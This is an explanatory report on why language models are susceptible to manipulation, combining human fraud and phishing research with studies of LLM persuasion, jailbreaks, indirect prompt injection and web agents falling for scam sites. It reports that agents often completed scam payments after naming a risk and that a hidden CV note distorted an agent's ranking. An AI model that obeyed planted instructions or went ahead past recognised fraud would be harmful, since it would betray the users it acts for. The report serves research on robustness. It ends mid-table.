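# Which dispositions make language models susceptible to manipulation by adversarial users

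## What does it mean to be susceptible to manipulation?

Susceptibility to manipulation is the extent to which an attempt at influence changes what its target does. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, largely through advertising, requests for favours and fraud. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions from the public and carry out tasks for them. Researchers have therefore also begun to study why the same message manipulates one model but not another.

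Suppose two people receive the same fraudulent message about an unpaid delivery fee. One pays and the other deletes it. The one who pays may be a trusting person, but she may also have been waiting for a parcel, read the message at the end of a long shift, or never heard of this kind of fraud. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) sorts such influences by how long they last. Workload, stress and attention change within minutes or hours, while personality, expertise and culture change slowly. A reader under acute stress may focus on the alarming text of an email and miss the odd address above it. The review found that heavy workload, stress and lack of relevant knowledge all raise susceptibility, but it found no clear answer on personality.

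Suppose that two models receive the same manipulative request and only one grants it. There are many possible reasons. Their developers may have trained them on different data or towards different standards of refusal. One may have cautious instructions from the company that deployed it, or a persona, which is a character it has to play. The conversations before the request may also differ. Chance matters too, because assistants usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a single pair of answers, and should instead try to explain differences in how often models grant manipulative requests, measured over many runs and many requests.

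### Which kinds of influence need a deceived target

Persuasion is the broadest term in use. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises its meaning in social psychology as producing effects beyond mere exposure to a message. The central case is attitude change, a shift in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, an idea or a policy. A sound argument or an attractive spokesman can change attitudes without any falsehood.

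The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but reports that philosophers disagree about how to define it. Some treat it as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, guilt or the threat of withdrawn friendship. Such pressure can manipulate without deceiving. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent who gives in need not believe anything false. Under Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, one manipulates by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. This doesn't explain what the two methods have in common, but it suits language models because attacks on them use both.

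Scams and social engineering both depend on deception. A scam obtains money, goods or information under false pretences. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) regard scams as illegitimate marketing offers, so they expect the psychology of ordinary selling to apply to them. Social engineering is the wider category of obtaining information, access or money by deceiving the target rather than by breaking the technology. The definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *social engineering* all involve tricking or deceiving a person.

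A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use a false story, but others contain no story. For example, the taxonomy of attacks in NIST (2025) includes requests recast in a form that safety training did not cover, and text that a search algorithm has found to make refusal less likely. It is unclear what it would mean for such text to deceive the model.

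In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. (NIST calls this variety indirect prompt injection.) The attack is possible because models take in data and instructions through the same channel, and the victim is often the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a type of social engineering in which someone misleads the model, but the history in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) suggests that the two are less closely tied. Early injections could be bare instructions, which models often followed without any pretext. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers added pretexts, and the most effective attacks came to resemble social engineering.

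The type of attack matters for any claim about dispositions. A trusting manner could plausibly make a model easier to fool with a false story, but it is much less obvious why it would make the model more vulnerable to a string of characters that an algorithm found by trial and error.

### Four outcomes that pass under one name

Writers call a model "manipulated" after any of four quite different events.

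The model may accept a false claim. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by having one model, the persuader, argue for a wrong answer to a factual question before a second model, the listener, answers it. The persuader's success rate is the share of facts on which the listener adopts the wrong answer, and the listener's resistance is one minus that share. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) put nine models through three rounds of persuasion. On a set of exam-style questions, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in just 27.32% of cases, though GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is no guide to current models. The experiments also tested persuasion towards the right answer, which is sensible because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on resistance but be impossible to correct.

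The model may also grant a request that it should refuse, which is the aim of a jailbreak. It can comply even while describing the request accurately, so it need not have accepted anything false. Deciding whether a reply counts as compliance requires a person, a rule or another model, and each brings its own problems.

A model can also be scammed while acting for someone. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built harmless copies of 363 scam websites to test web agents, which are models that click, type and pay on a user's behalf. Every site displayed a warning sign before the final step, such as making a payment or giving up a password. Agents built on six models took that step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues label all 492 of these runs "deceived", but the word fits some of them badly because in 220 the agent had named a risk and continued anyway.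 When asked outright whether a site was fraudulent, the models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which fell for the most scams when acting as an agent, recognised 98% of them when asked. Most of the failure seems to come from agents not stopping after they notice a problem.

Finally, a model may obey instructions planted in what it reads. This differs from being cheated, though both can begin on a hostile web page. A cheated agent is still carrying out its user's task when it falls for a scam written for human customers, whereas an agent that obeys a planted instruction abandons that task for someone else's.

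Whether a model prone to one of these is also prone to the others is an empirical question, and at least one study gives reason not to assume so. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued models out of their stated positions on controversial topics and then gave them other tasks. After persuasion, agents doing web research took 56% longer than the baseline, but how readily an agent changed its stated position did not reliably predict how much its later behaviour shifted. This is a hard test because the later tasks were unrelated to the persuasion, but it does distinguish changing a stated position from acting differently.

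### Susceptibility and baseline compliance

A model's susceptibility to manipulation depends on how much an influence tactic changes its compliance. For example, model A might grant a request 5% of the time when a user simply asks and 25% of the time when the user applies some tactic, while model B grants the same request 50% and 60% of the time. A is more susceptible because the tactic raises its compliance by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for B. B still complies more often in both conditions, so anyone worried about the content of the replies should worry more about B.

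The plain-request figure is baseline compliance, and susceptibility is the change from it:

susceptibility = compliance under the tactic − compliance with the plain request

Susceptibility can also be measured as the share of a model's refusals that the tactic turns into compliance. By this measure A and B are nearly equal, since the tactic turned 20 of A's 95 refusals per hundred (21%) and 10 of B's 50 (20%). The difference in percentage points is easier to read, so this report uses it from here on. But a model with a high baseline has less room to rise, so a comparison between models with very different baselines should show both figures.

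Real models can differ in the direction of the change as well as its size. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a tactic in which the user makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Each of the 60 small requests asked for a critical opinion about a class of institutions, so none was dangerous. Four of the nine models show the pattern. Two are Anthropic's Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, and the other two come from OpenAI and Google.

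| Model | Plain request | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.6 sol was the most compliant of the four models when simply asked, but the tactic made it less compliant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within five points of each other before the tactic and 64 points apart after it. Baseline compliance would not have predicted either result.

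The middle column shows that asking one harmless question beforehand lowered compliance on every model. Measured from that column, the tactic would appear to raise Haiku 4.5's compliance by 13.5 points, but it lowers compliance by 16 points compared with the plain request. Jordan calculates that switching the baseline this way would overturn the conclusion for five of the nine models. Jordan also kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in screening, so none of these percentages describes a model's compliance in general.

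Many studies use "susceptibility" for the raw rate at which a model changes its position under persuasion, which can rank models in the wrong order. Jeong and colleagues measure the share of trials in which a model changes its position and sticks to the change. For the small model llama-3.1-8b, that share was 86.7% with no tactic and between 65.8% and 80.6% with each of five tactics. For gpt-4.1-nano, it rose from 51.5% to between 63.3% and 69.4%. The Llama model has the higher raw rate averaged over the tactics, but the tactics made it *less* likely to change its position. It seems more unsteady than persuadable, since it changed position in almost nine out of ten trials without any tactic.

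Measuring susceptibility to scams requires a slightly different baseline, the same demand without the pretence. Wu and colleagues instead compared scam sites with honest ones, on which the agents completed 94% to 100% of tasks. This comparison rules out an agent avoiding scams by refusing everything, but it does not isolate the effect of the pretence. The figures of 11% to 35% are therefore rates of being cheated, not strictly measures of susceptibility.

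### Dispositions, predictors and correlations

A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a model could likewise be disposed to yield to flattery even if nobody ever flattered it. A trait is a disposition that differs between individuals and shows across many situations. Montañez and colleagues similarly describe human personality as differences in thought, feeling and behaviour that stay *relatively* consistent. They stress "relatively" because behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. Modic and colleagues likewise treat persuadability as a characteristic of the person being persuaded, but add that the plausibility of the story affects it.

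A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of a tactic's effect. According to the research that Jordan reviews, retreating from a large request to a small one works on people within a single continuing interaction, but can backfire when a different person makes the second request. The requester's identity is therefore a moderator. A trait can also be a moderator, but only if it widens or narrows the gap in compliance between requests made with and without the tactic. If very obliging models granted 20 percentage points more of all requests, with or without a tactic, obligingness would predict compliance but not susceptibility.

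The remaining pair of terms is predictor and criterion. The predictor is what one measures beforehand, and the criterion is the outcome it is meant to predict. They have to be measured separately, or the explanation becomes circular. For example, "the model was fooled because it is gullible" explains nothing if the only evidence of its gullibility is that it was fooled. One could give the same explanation for any model after any failure, so it doesn't help predict which model will fail. Circularity can also be less obvious, as when the predictor and criterion share test questions or scoring.

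Researchers usually express the link between a predictor and a criterion as a correlation, *r*. To compute it, they convert each individual's two scores to the number of standard deviations (the typical spread) above or below the average, multiply the two, and average the products over all individuals. The result ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect positive one). Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a linear relation with the other accounts for.

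In a realistic example, Modic and colleagues used a 54-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion to predict, among other things, how believable respondents had found ten common kinds of fraud. The rank correlation was .246, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. If two bell-shaped measures correlate at .25, about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on one will be in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. The tendency is real but too weak to be a good basis for judging any one person. The effect of the refused-request tactic on people is smaller still, with an *r* of .07 to .15 across the syntheses that Jordan cites.

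The number of cases matters as much as the size of *r*. Modic and colleagues calculated their correlation from more than 5,600 people, enough to distinguish it clearly from zero. Studies of language models often compare six or nine models. With nine, a correlation has to reach about .67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a correlation as strong as the one between the questionnaire and belief in scams would almost always go undetected.

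## Which people fall for scams and phishing?

Researchers have been trying to describe the typical fraud victim for about thirty years. Much of the recent work concerns phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trustworthy sender, usually by email, to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Phishing is well suited to research because researchers can send harmless imitations and record who clicks. They also ask volunteers to sort real emails from fake ones, and question people who have lost money. These methods measure different outcomes, and their results often conflict about who is vulnerable.

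### What the different methods measure

Surveys of victims cover the most harmful frauds, such as investment schemes and false romances, which would be unethical to stage as experiments. However, they measure victims' traits after the fraud. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 409 students who had been victims with 409 people from the same university who reported no fraud. The victims scored higher on a gullibility questionnaire and lower on truth-seeking, which is part of a questionnaire on critical thinking. But a student who has lost money to a scammer has good reason to describe herself as gullible, so the gullibility score may partly be a result of the fraud. The screening also differed between the groups. Huang and colleagues dropped 199 of 608 self-reported victims for failing attention checks, while their totals imply that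 they dropped no one from the comparison pool for that reason.

Sorting tasks don't rely on memory, and they give everyone the same emails. In a study by Sarno, Harris and Black, 1,000 paid online participants decided which emails were phishing and got 72% right (Staloch, 2023, *Younger, more extroverted, and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable*). But participants know some of the emails are fake, and someone who can spot a fake when asked to may not look for one when busy. The web agents that Wu and colleagues tested had the same gap between recognising scams and avoiding them.

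In field experiments on phishing, researchers send people simulated phishing emails without telling them it is a test. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, combined the results of 48 papers and found that on average 21% of recipients did what the email asked. Rates for different kinds of experiment ranged from 4% to 68%, and almost none of the variation between measurements came from chance. The 21% average therefore depends as much on which emails the researchers sent as on who received them.

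Sommestad and Karlzén call this rate "susceptibility", but strictly it is a compliance rate because it has no baseline. One of their experiments did start with a genuine information email, though. Only about 40% of recipients clicked its link, and those who did later fell for phishing slightly more often than recipients as a whole (18–19% against 14–17%). Some people who look gullible in a field experiment may just be more likely to read and act on their email.

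The evidence that sorting tasks predict behaviour in the field is weak. Only one of three tests showed a relation between people's answers to scenarios on paper and their response to simulated phishing.

### Age, sex and training

*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) reviewed 82 studies, some with sorting tasks and some with simulated attacks. Only 37 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies into one estimate.

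Of the 26 studies that examined age, 14 found no significant relation, nine found younger people more vulnerable and two found the opposite. The pooled estimate suggests that older people are less susceptible, but it comes from six studies at most. It excludes by far the largest study of age in the review, which used a different kind of statistical test. That study, with more than 56,000 people, found older people more susceptible.

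Fraud in general may follow a different pattern from phishing. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports no consensus on whether older adults are defrauded more often. It cites work in which susceptibility to financial fraud rose with age among older adults living in the community, and suggests cognitive decline as a cause, since it brings slower processing, more distraction and false memories. These findings could all be true, because many phishing studies compare students with people of working age, whereas cognitive decline mostly comes later. Vulnerability could therefore fall through adulthood and rise again in old age.

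Of 35 studies, 24 found no significant difference between men and women, but men did better when Baki and Verma pooled the 19 usable results. Small studies often miss a small difference that shows up when their data are combined, so counting significant findings can mislead. In the American studies the gap was 0.24 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 57 times in 100. In studies from other single countries it was 0.08. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing* (2024), however, which used five large national surveys, found men somewhat more susceptible than women, and younger people somewhat more susceptible than older ones.

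Some reported differences between men and women are much larger. According to Tornblad, Jones and colleagues, in *Characteristics that Predict Phishing Susceptibility*, 53% of women and 14% of men fell for the phishing in a 2013 experiment by Halevi and colleagues. Baki and Verma list that sample as 100 people, 17 of them women, so the 53% amounts to nine women.

Training has a clearer effect than age or sex. Across ten studies, it improved detection by 0.68 standard deviations for emails and 1.68 for websites. In field experiments, trained people were about 0.4 times as likely to comply as untrained people, but the margin of error runs from 0.1 to 1.3, so the results are also consistent with no effect. The benefit may also fade. Lastdrager and colleagues taught children aged 8 to 13 to recognise phishing, and the improvement had disappeared four weeks later.

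### Personality

Most personality research uses the Big Five, which describes people by five broad traits. Montañez and colleagues define them as openness (willingness to experience new things), conscientiousness (self-discipline and competence), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being cooperative and eager to help) and neuroticism (a tendency to negative feelings such as guilt, anger and fear). In the sorting task of Sarno, Harris and Black, agreeable people were easier to fool and conscientious people harder, as one might expect given that agreeable people like to help and conscientious people check. The earlier studies that Tornblad and colleagues reviewed gave less consistent results.

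| People high in | Sorting task, 1,000 people | Earlier phishing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | more vulnerable | more vulnerable in one study |
| Extraversion | more vulnerable | findings in both directions |
| Conscientiousness | less vulnerable | more vulnerable in one study, less in another |
| Neuroticism | more vulnerable | more vulnerable in two studies, in one of them only among women |
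| Openness | no result given | more vulnerable in one study, less in another |

The neuroticism result that held only among women comes from the same 2013 work by Halevi and colleagues, so it seems to be based on 17 people. The right-hand column as a whole also makes personality look more important than it would if every null result had equal weight, because Tornblad and colleagues were cataloguing predictors and drew mainly on the significant ones in each paper.

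Sommestad and Karlzén counted null results and found that most tests of the Big Five in field experiments were not significant. The same was true of agreeableness and trust, the two traits most obviously connected to being deceived. These results are hard to reconcile with a large effect of agreeableness on phishing, but the traits could still have small effects. The median field study had 248 participants, so a correlation had to reach about .12 to be significant, and most studies would miss one of .05 or .10.

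### Impulsiveness, reflection and trust

In the sorting task, impulsive people misclassified more phishing emails as genuine, as would be expected if people fall for scams because they don't stop to think. They were also less confident in their answers, which suggests they were somewhat aware of the weakness.

Another approach is to measure how people reason, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Three of the studies in Tornblad and colleagues' review found that people with higher scores handled phishing better. Two found the reverse, including one by Parsons and colleagues (2019) with 985 participants, in which impulsive people did better on a questionnaire measure as well. In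 the five national surveys, reflection scores and willingness to share personal data both predicted susceptibility.

Sarno, Harris and Black suggest that the conflict may arise because impulsive people take extra care when they know a study is about phishing, which would hide the effect of the trait. If so, impulsiveness should matter more when participants don't know what the researchers are testing. This fits an earlier experiment by Parsons and colleagues (2013), in which reflective people had an advantage among participants who didn't know its purpose, but one experiment can't settle the matter.

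The evidence on self-control is similar. The fraud victims that Huang and colleagues surveyed had poorer self-control than the comparison group, but once the analysis accounted for the other measures, only gullibility and truth-seeking were consistently linked to being defrauded.

Several studies found that people who generally think well of others are easier to phish. Wright and Marett (2010) found no such effect, but did find that people with a suspicious view of humanity were harder to phish, so trust and suspicion are not simple opposites. Alseadon's and Workman's research groups found that submissive or obedient people were more susceptible, and Alseadon's group found this in two countries. This is one of the few personality findings in the review with no reported contradiction, though few people seem to have tested it.

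### Knowledge and overconfidence

Knowing about computers protects people less than one would expect. In Baki and Verma's review, the pooled effect of background knowledge just missed significance, but only six studies were usable. In the field experiments, self-reported knowledge of security was associated with fewer successful attacks in five tests and more in one, with no significant difference in another five.

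People who know more about investing may even be at greater risk of investment fraud. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) cites one study in which almost three-quarters of the victims interviewed knew little about investing, and another in which victims were more financially literate than the general population. One explanation is overconfidence, since people who believe they understand a field may check less. But financially literate people are also more likely to be looking for investments, which gives them more chances to buy a fraudulent one. In another study, many of the 31 investment-fraud victims had looked for information and consulted experts or relatives before paying, but what they found was inconclusive or supported the fraud.

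Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, examined overconfidence in a newer setting, where an attacker tampers with an AI agent, which then misleads its user. They gave 303 people three tasks each. In one, an agent helped choose a job candidate, but a note hidden in one CV had distorted the agent's ranking. Beforehand, about three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd.

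People with advanced technical expertise noticed less often than the others, 6.8% of the time against 9.6%. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues think that experts judge the quality of an agent's work and assume that it has worked honestly. That is plausible, but the overall gap is under three percentage points between groups of 69 and 114 people, which could easily be chance. Chance would rarely produce the difference by education, though. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time, and people with less education 10.7%.

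Confidence made no detectable difference to who noticed. People who trusted the agent little during the task noticed far more often than those who trusted it (23% against 7%), but noticing something wrong would itself reduce trust. It is unclear whether trust before the tasks mattered. Those who noticed had started with slightly lower average trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), but when Li and colleagues divided participants into high and low initial trust, the two groups noticed equally often. The study also counted any report of something unusual as noticing, so a person who finds fault with everything would score well.

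### Believing, responding and losing money

Modic and colleagues divide scam compliance into three stages: finding the offer plausible, responding to it, and losing money or something else of value. They separate these stages because a person can find an offer plausible without responding, or respond without losing anything.

To predict these stages, they built the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, whose weak correlation with belief in scams was described earlier. They had 779 paid online respondents answer 138 questions from nine existing questionnaires. They then discarded unreliable questions and used factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike. This left 54 questions in ten groups. Some groups concern reactions to other people, such as social influence and the need to be consistent. Others concern self-control, sensation seeking, thinking ahead, attitudes to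 risk and advertising, or the wish to own unusual things.

Modic and colleagues then asked 6,609 people, recruited through the BBC Future website, about ten common kinds of fraud. In the previous three years, 42% had responded to at least one and 22% had lost something. The table gives odds ratios for some of the predictors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number the odds are multiplied by when the predictor rises by one point. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

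| Predictor | Finding a scam plausible | Responding | Losing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 1.37* | 1.10* | 1.04 |
| Self-control | 1.23* | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Wish for uniqueness | 1.19* | 1.17* | 1.07* |
| Sensation seeking | 1.14* | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Risk preferences | 1.10 | 1.09* | 0.98 |
| Found a scam plausible | – | 2.22* | 1.41* |
| Responded to a scam | – | – | 11.76* |

A high score on the self-control questions appears to mean low self-control. Social influence has the largest ratio of any trait. About 18% of respondents had found at least one of the scams plausible. For a person with that average chance, scoring one point higher on social influence would raise it to about 24%.

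Different traits seem to matter at the three stages of believing a scam, responding to it and losing something to it. Self-control and sensation seeking predicted who believed a scam, but did not help predict who responded once the model included belief. Attitude to risk predicted who responded, but narrowly missed significance for belief. Only the wish for uniqueness was significant at all three stages, and thinking ahead was significant at none. Modic and colleagues count three questionnaire scales as predictors of loss, but two pass only a more lenient test.

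Poor self-control could still cost people money by making scams more believable to them. The later models would not capture this effect because they already include belief and response, so they measure only what a trait adds beyond those earlier stages.

The whole questionnaire explains little. A statistic that roughly corresponds to the share of variation explained was .10 for believing a scam, .07 for responding to one and .31 for losing something to one. Most of the .31 comes from using "responded to a scam" as a predictor, and people usually have to respond to a scam to lose money to it.

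Interviews with victims suggest why traits might matter less as a scam goes on. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, spoke to 17 young victims in China and separated traits they already had, such as trust and impatience, from states that the scammer built up, such as agitation and a distorted view of the situation. Some victims who had first believed the scammer out of gullibility later grew suspicious, but kept believing because they had already handed over a large sum. Huang and colleagues drew a similar sequence from 71 interviews. The scammer first gains trust, then stirs up fear or desire, until the victim finds it hard to stop. Both accounts rely on victims' memories.

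### Who gets counted as a victim

Suppose that people in two groups fall for 1% of the scams they receive. If each person in the first group receives 10 scams a year and each person in the second receives 40, about 10% of the first group and 33% of the second will be victims in a year. A researcher who surveyed them would find that victims were more than three times as common in the second group, and might wrongly conclude that its members were more gullible.

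People vary a good deal in how exposed they are to scams. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* studied older people whom investigators had already confirmed as fraud victims. Those who entered prize draws, opened marketing mail, answered unknown calls or stayed on the line with telemarketers reported more frequent fraud. But exposure can depend partly on disposition. A person may stay on the line because she is polite or trusting, so an analysis that controls for such habits may also remove part of the trait's effect.

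Surveys and police records also miss some fraud, because victims are often ashamed and some never discover that they were cheated. In *SELF-REPORTED FRAUD VERSUS OBSERVED VICTIMIZATION INCIDENTS*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 known victims of mass-marketing scams, with an average age of about 75, and compared the fraud they reported with US Postal Inspection Service records of mail fraud against them.

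Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks predicted both the number of frauds people reported and the number in postal records. Loneliness predicted only the self-reported frauds, while being female and having less social contact predicted only those in the records. Lonely people may be readier to mention fraud in a survey, or they may suffer more of the kinds that postal records don't cover, such as telephone fraud. A study that used only self-reports would have identified loneliness as a risk factor but missed being female and having less social contact. Everyone in the sample was already a victim, so the results concern how often victims are defrauded and may not apply to who becomes a victim.

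*Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* notes that most research on financial fraud has focused on older adults. That choice of whom to study would also make the typical victim in the literature old.

### Traits compared with the message and the moment

In Sommestad and Karlzén's field experiments, 116 of the 140 statistical tests concerned the recipient, and most of these gave insignificant or mixed results. Far fewer tests concerned the message, but it made more difference. Adding an established persuasion tactic, such as an appeal to authority or urgency, made people 2.6 times as likely to comply, and adapting the email to its recipients made them 1.5 times as likely.

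The scam's story had the largest effect. When researchers sent two scams to the same population, the more successful one worked 5.9 times as often on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which scam was "better" after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below one. But some of the differences are too large for this to explain. In one experiment, a credit card scam fooled 0.3% of its targets and a message about course registration fooled 37%.

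The supposed sender can matter nearly as much. In another experiment, 72% of recipients complied when the email seemed to come from someone they knew, and 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger. This change multiplied the odds of complying by about 13, while one more point on the persuasion questionnaire's social influence scale multiplied the odds of recalling having believed a scam by 1.37. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ. But a point on that scale is about one standard deviation, so changing the sender would usually affect a person's chances more than even a large difference in the trait.

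Timing also affects whether people fall for phishing. People found an email about a missed call more believable if they had missed one. Cofense, a security company that runs simulated attacks for employers, saw the success rate of one email about an online order rise from 4.4% to 18.4% between two successive quarters of 2018.

People may still have stable differences in how easily they are deceived. A single click is a poor measure of a lasting tendency, just as one exam question is a poor measure of ability, and random variation in who clicks weakens every correlation with clicking. Li and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that studied AI agents, found in a university phishing campaign that people who clicked on one link were more likely to click on another the following week. Either a disposition or a lasting circumstance, such as a job with a crowded inbox, could explain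 this. To tell them apart, researchers would have to send the same people many different messages under different conditions, which is hard to do before they realise they are in an experiment.

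## Which traits make particular influence tactics work better on people?

A trait could strongly affect people's susceptibility to one tactic even if it has no average effect on their susceptibility to scams. Suppose deferential people are 20 percentage points more likely than others to obey a supposed official, but 20 points less likely to respond to a supposed bargain. A study that used equal numbers of both messages would find no average effect of deference. Psychologists have therefore looked for traits that make particular tactics more or less effective.

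### Taking in a message and yielding to it

In 1968 the social psychologist William McGuire divided influence into two steps. The recipient first has to take the message in, which requires attention and understanding, and then has to yield to it. The chance of influence is the product of the two:

chance of influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it once taken in

One trait can push these chances in opposite directions. An intelligent listener, for example, may follow a complicated argument more easily but also find more faults in it. The table uses invented figures for such a trait.

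| Level of the trait | Takes the message in | Yields | Influenced | Influenced if the message is easy | Influenced if the message is convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The original message works best on people with a moderate level of the trait, who understand it more often than people low in the trait and accept it more often than people high in it. A message that everyone has a 0.9 chance of understanding works best on people low in the trait, while one that anyone who understands it has a 0.9 chance of accepting works best on people high in it. The same trait can therefore make people easier or harder to influence, depending on the message.

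The model also shows how a study could miss a real effect. For the original message, the linear correlation between the trait and influence is zero, because influence rises and then falls by the same amount as the trait increases. A researcher who compared only people low and high in the trait would find that the message influenced both groups equally.

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested these predictions in a 1992 meta-analysis. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood explain this by saying that people with low self-esteem had trouble taking in the message, while people with high self-esteem tended not to yield. More intelligent people were harder to influence, with no peak at moderate intelligence. McGuire's model can explain this if most of the messages were easy to understand.

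That flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can fit a rise, a fall or a peak after the fact. A proper test needs a separate measure of whether people took in the message, such as their memory of its arguments. Still, the model may explain why some victims of investment fraud know more about finance than the general population, since someone who can't follow a pitch is unlikely to be persuaded by its details.

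### Good arguments and surface cues

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the decades after McGuire's formula. Unlike the formula, it distinguishes people who yield to an argument from people who yield to the person making it. Elaboration is the amount of thought someone gives to the arguments in a message. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that people need both motivation and ability to think a message through. When they have both, the quality of the arguments matters most. Otherwise they rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's fame or the number of arguments. In the model, these two ways of responding are the ends of a continuum.

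Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which students read a magazine advertisement that contained strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality made more difference to students who were highly involved with the product, while the choice of endorser made more difference to those who were less involved.

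The effect of adding arguments can vary between studies. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. People who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. The others were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. Here extra arguments worked on the people who were paying attention, although the elaboration likelihood model often treats the number of arguments as a surface cue.

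The effect of involvement on persuasion depends on what people have at stake. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly found that people with a practical stake in an issue were more persuaded by strong arguments, while people whose values were at stake were harder to persuade.

These experiments varied the situation. The corresponding trait is need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking. Researchers usually measure it with an 18-item questionnaire in which people describe themselves, whereas the Cognitive Reflection Test gives them puzzles to solve. *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* examined the questionnaire in 87 samples totalling 90,215 people.

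If the elaboration likelihood model is right, need for cognition should make people more responsive to strong arguments and less responsive to weak ones. It need not change how persuadable they are overall. Early experiments found this pattern, but later ones give a less certain picture:

- **Many Labs 3**, in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, tested 2,365 people. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, strong arguments were more compelling than weak ones. The difference accounted for about 3% of the variation. However, need for cognition did not reliably change it.
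- **A revised procedure** by Luttrell, Petty and Xu did find the expected interaction. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated it with 1,219 people in nine places and found the interaction again, but much smaller. It accounted for roughly 2.5% of the variation. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3.
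- **A small health trial**, *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, gave 50 people messages about physical activity, designed either for careful thought or for quick impressions. Need for cognition did not change which design worked. But a simple experiment of this size would detect an interaction as small as Ebersole and colleagues' only about one time in five. It would need around 310 people to have a four-in-five chance.

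The broader claim that argument quality matters more when people think carefully has better support. Simply Psychology describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter that pooled 134 effects and found this pattern, though most of the experiments used students and artificial topics. Critics also object that researchers rarely measure how carefully people think. Instead, researchers infer careful thinking from people's response to argument quality, then use it to explain that response. A questionnaire given beforehand avoids part of this circularity because its predictions about who will respond to good arguments can be wrong.

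Careful thought does not always protect people from persuasion, because strong messages prompt favourable thoughts. Distraction interrupts those thoughts and makes the messages less persuasive. But it can make weak messages more persuasive by interrupting objections. If most scams rest on weak arguments, busy readers should be easier to cheat, which fits the finding that heavy workload raises susceptibility.

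### Cialdini's principles and the Big Five

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted common influence tactics by the tendencies they exploit. He originally listed six principles and added a seventh, unity, in 2016. *Users’ Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems* (Alslaity and Tran, 2021) defines and illustrates the original six.

| Principle | The tendency it uses | An ordinary example |
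|---|---|---|
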